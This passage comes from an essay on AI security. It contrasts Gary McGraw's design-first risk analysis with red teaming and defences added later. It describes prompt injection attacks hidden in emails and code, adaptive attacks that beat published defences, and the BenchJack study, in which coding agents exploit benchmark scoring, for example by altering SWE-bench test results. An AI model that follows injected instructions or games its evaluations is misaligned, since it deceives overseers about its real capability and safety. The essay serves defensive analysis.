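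Buyers also have more control than McGraw's talk of a black box suggests. Five of the six decisions in the refund example need no information from the vendor, because they concern the firm's own tickets, tests, records and payment program. For data:2:transfer, the firm depends on the vendor to make hidden behaviour less likely, but it can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do. Alhajjar and colleagues likewise found that many of the most serious vulnerabilities were in context windows (the text a model works from when it answers) and in systems that fetch documents for the model. Application builders often control both. Such controls work well for a $50 refund but less well when the model's judgement is the whole product, as in medical diagnosis, because no simple program can check the answer.

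### Who uses the lists

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the 2020 report in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found the 78 risks awkward to use. Some overlap, and he couldn't tell which problems belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage. The list also mixes actions an attacker might take, things that could go wrong, and consequences. Some names puzzled him too, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data.

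The refund example supports his point. The engineer could just as easily have filed the fraudulent tickets under raw:2:trustworthiness or assembly:2:annotation as under poisoning. Shostack himself thought the ten system-wide risks were in addition to the 78, but McGraw includes them in the 78. Since an expert reviewer misread the structure, a busy product team probably will too.

Shostack also asked how the group expected people to use the list, and whether it had in mind a series of meetings among senior engineers. He compared the list with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that a team can remember while reviewing a design. BIML's list seemed to him more like a library. He concluded that it was more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool, though somebody could build a tool from it.

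The clearest case of outside use of BIML's work is at RAND. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) advises developers and policy staff on which protections to adopt. A chapter of the guide, RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), uses BIML's work as the foundation for organising threats. RAND adopted the 2019 classification of attacks into six categories, but not the 78 design risks, which McGraw considers the larger contribution. Its researchers also rated each kind of attack from low to high for difficulty and for consequences, which BIML had not done. Documented use of the 78 or the 81 risks by a standards body is hard to find.

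No published study appears to have tested whether teams that use BIML's lists build safer systems, or even find more risks than they would without them. Shostack pointed out that people could test how well the document works for its intended readers, and guessed that specialists in machine learning security would get the most from it. A simple trial would be to give several teams the same design, let half of them use the list, and compare what they find. Other methods have had at least some testing. *FRAME (2025)* describes an automated risk assessment for system owners who aren't experts in attacks on machine learning, and its developers tried it on six real-world cases. They tested whether the method was practical and adaptable, not whether it made the owners' systems harder to attack.

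## Does security designed in do better than defences added later?

Instead of analysing the design, a company can build its system and then have people or programs attack it, a practice AI developers call red teaming. McGraw objects to companies concluding that a system is safe because the attacks failed. In a 2024 discussion with Farrow, he dismissed red teaming in obscene terms as a way to find out whether a model is safe, giving the reason that "You cannot pen test your way to security."

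A failed attack shows only that the attack didn't work that time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while writing software. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that measured only single attempts could have reported that the model resisted about 95% of attacks, but that figure would have understated the risk from an attacker who kept trying.

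McGraw was also angry that the White House had backed an event where volunteers attacked AI systems at DEF CON, a hacking conference. He accused the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of believing that a new system is secure if it survives the known attacks.

He does value attacks as one part of security work. Penetration testing is third among his seven touchpoints, and McGraw, in *Software [In]security*, a column for the publisher InformIT, argued that building and breaking should inform each other. He thought the field did too much breaking because it was more fun to watch. He noted that his books about attacks outsold his books about defence by three to one.

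### Can a benchmark measure security?

In May 2026 BIML extended the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score and compare models. The summary of its report *No Security Meter for AI* compares AI security with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. People now talk about prompt injection and red teaming, and BIML considers the field just as immature.

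In an interview for *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026), McGraw distinguished how well an AI system performs security tasks, which today's benchmarks mostly measure, from how secure the system itself is. A model could be excellent at finding holes in software and still follow instructions in a malicious email. In *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recommended BIML's work as a "good report" but added no argument of his own.

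BIML's summary cites a University of California, Berkeley, study of eight benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team built an agent that attacked the scoring system instead of solving the tasks. It scored about 100% on six benchmarks, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. BIML describes all eight results as near-perfect, which overstates the OSWorld score.

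The same group then audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark awards scores and where the scoring relies on something the system under test can change. The agent searches those places for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had compiled from past incidents, then writes a cheat and runs it under the same conditions as an honest attempt. The cheats earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the audit found 219 flaws. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair software, but the agent's submission could alter the test results that determined its grade.

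The study shows that a high benchmark score may mean very little, but it doesn't directly test BIML's claim about security, because these benchmarks measure how well agents do various jobs. The case against security benchmarks rests more on McGraw's older point about testing, because a benchmark is a fixed list of challenges and an attacker can try something that isn't on it.

### The case for adding security later

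Jeremiah Grossman, a veteran of web security, thinks people expect too much of design. In *AI Security will be Bolted On* (Grossman, 2026), he argues that designers can't defend against techniques nobody has discovered. He names ten well-known kinds of attack, including buffer overflows, that he says nobody anticipated when the underlying technologies were new. In his view, defenders learn what matters after release, from research and actual breaches, and spending on theoretical risks leaves them less money to address whatever causes real losses. He concludes that some AI security will always be added later and that the firms that adapt fastest will do best.

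Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, partly agrees. He told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, so companies have to keep attacking their own systems, updating their defences and preparing to recover. His view is hard to reconcile with McGraw's description of NIST two years earlier.

Grossman is right that designers can't foresee everything, but he goes too far when he says the industry would have solved cybersecurity already if secure design were enough. Many firms never tried very hard to design securely, so continued insecurity doesn't show how well secure design works when firms do try.

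McGraw's earlier work suggests a reply to Grossman's essay, although applying it there is an inference. Architectural risk analysis looks for weak design as well as known attacks, and one good design decision can defeat attacks that nobody has invented yet. Seven of Grossman's ten examples exploit mistakes in how a program handles memory. A programming language that checks every use of memory blocks most of these seven, even if its designers have never heard of them.

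In a more recent example, BIML's January 2020 list of 78 risks included the risk that a system would confuse data with commands, more than two and a half years before anyone coined the term "prompt injection". That is a real but modest success for the method, since the risk didn't make the top ten and a designer couldn't have learned from the entry how thoroughly language models would mix data and commands.

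McGraw (2002) also addressed cost in *Building Secure Software*, his side of the 2002 exchange with Hoglund, citing figures from the engineering company TRW. Fixing a defect cost more than $10,000 during testing or maintenance, but less than $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. These figures cover software defects in general. They don't measure how many of the security risks a team pays to address would never lead to an attack, which is Grossman's worry. The gap might be wider for a foundation model, since correcting a bad decision about training data can mean retraining the model.

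McGraw doesn't insist on design alone, either. In the same article he said that people who can't improve the software they use "can and should" protect it with added tools. Most companies that buy access to a foundation model are in that position. A year later he co-wrote *Bacon ice cream* (Cheswick, Kocher and colleagues, 2003), whose subtitle refers to "the best mix of proactive and reactive security".

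Grossman wants companies to concentrate on the places where an AI system can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to "constrain them aggressively". An engineer doing an architectural risk analysis would give much the same advice. McGraw and Grossman differ mostly over how much a team can learn before release, and therefore over where it should spend its money. Both also have commercial interests. McGraw advises technology companies including Starseer and Vaultree, and Grossman's essay ends by promoting a security product.

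### Patching good and bad designs

An experiment by Wang and colleagues bears directly on this disagreement. After BenchJack had broken each benchmark, a second coding agent patched the flaws, and the original cheat then almost always failed. But when BenchJack looked for new cheats, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Others, including SWE-bench Verified, were still easy to cheat.

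This is penetrate and patch in miniature. Somebody who reran only the old attack would have thought that nearly every benchmark was fixed.

The researchers attribute the difference to design. The benchmarks that stayed repaired tended to keep the agent well separated from the scoring program, while in some of the others the two ran in the same process. They describe the flaws in those weaker benchmarks as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone", a view that closely matches McGraw's. On the four better designs, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%. On two of them, OSWorld and WebArena, BenchJack could no longer cheat at all.

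The explanation is plausible but not fully established. The researchers identified the four better designs partly by seeing which benchmarks responded to patches, so it is unsurprising that further patches helped. The original audit also found major flaws in one of the four, SWE-bench Pro, including poor isolation. A better experiment would have judged the designs before anyone patched them.

This evidence could also support Grossman's view. BenchJack is an automated red team, and its list of flaws came from past incidents. Attack and repair worked well once the basic design was sound.

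### Prompt injection as a test

Companies have tried both approaches on prompt injection. Many early defences try to make the model recognise or ignore malicious text. Others limit what the model can do if it follows that text, on the assumption that it sometimes will.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences that try to make the model resist attacks. Some were aimed at prompt injection and others at jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed collections of old attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and beat most of the 12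 more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences worked by drawing the model's attention to the user's real request. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario. An attacker with fewer resources would presumably do worse, but the original figures clearly didn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

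In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why such defences have limited success. SQL injection is an older attack in which somebody types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text. A language model has no such separation, because it treats all its input as text from which to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

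He recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker can confuse the model. Ordinary code should limit what the model can do, and a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. He also wants companies to monitor for failed attempts, and says that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

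The history of SQL injection supports both sides in part. According to David C, attackers used it successfully for about a decade before better defaults made it rare. The industry therefore learned from losses, as Grossman would expect, but the lesson it learned was to change the design.

### Limiting what the model can do

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is an early design of the kind David C favours. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's address in an email and send her a report. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program that gets the address and then sends the report to it. That model never sees the email. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it can't send anything. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the second model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the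 program.

An attacker who wrote the email could still supply a false address, so CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before a sensitive action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes these two protections as stopping attackers from controlling what the system does and the data it uses. It also warns that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and recommends that reviewers look hardest at those exceptions.

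Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Losing seven percentage points of completed tasks seems acceptable for an assistant that can move money, but might not be for one that only suggests restaurants.

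The guarantee also has gaps. CaMeL's developers showed that information could leak indirectly through side channels. The reliability of labels also depends on the rules for assigning them. Most such systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text can accidentally defeat them.

A defence added later can work in a similar way. Progent, another system that Narisetty and colleagues discuss, checks each action against a set of rules and can be fitted to an existing agent without changing its internals. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, simpler still than Progent, checked each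 answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the people running the system knew which secrets to look for, but it was still a defence added to a finished model.

So when a company installs a defence seems to matter less than whether the defence depends on the model's judgement. The payment limits in the previous section's refund example don't depend on it, so they would work whether the firm added them before launch or a month later. Designing them early still helps, because it is easier to withhold a power from an assistant than to take it away once customers and other programs rely on it.

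Most of the evidence for designs like CaMeL comes from fixed attacks on benchmarks, the same method that made the 12 broken defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues make this criticism and ran a small test in which they attacked Progent with an approach adapted to it. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers used one small model and one type of adapted attack, and they say that a stronger attack might still work. The result is encouraging, but design-level defences haven't yet faced anything like the effort that Nasr and colleagues put into breaking those 12 defences.

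None of these studies comes from McGraw or BIML, so they are independent evidence for part of his case. However, Narisetty and colleagues analyse the defences using Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which BIML's 2020 report also drew on.

### What BSIMM can prove

If benchmarks can't measure security, buyers need another way to compare suppliers. BIML suggests looking at how a company works. According to its summary, software security moved from penetration testing, through code review and architectural risk analysis, to BSIMM, which records firms' security activities. BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI. An assessor might ask whether a developer records where its training data came from, or whether anyone reviewed the design before training began.

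Such questions are harder to game than a single score, but a company can still do every activity on a list badly. Carrying out many of BSIMM's activities shows that a firm has invested in security, but not whether its software has fewer vulnerabilities as a result.

Even if firms with more activities had safer software, the activities might not be the reason. Large banks can afford big security teams, but also experienced programmers, better tools and slower releases. A more convincing study would follow the same firms over time and check whether they had fewer serious vulnerabilities in comparable products after adopting a particular activity, such as architectural risk analysis. It would have to account for firms usually finding more problems when they first start looking harder. Breaches would be a worse measure, because they are rarer and a firm with poor monitoring may never notice its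 own.
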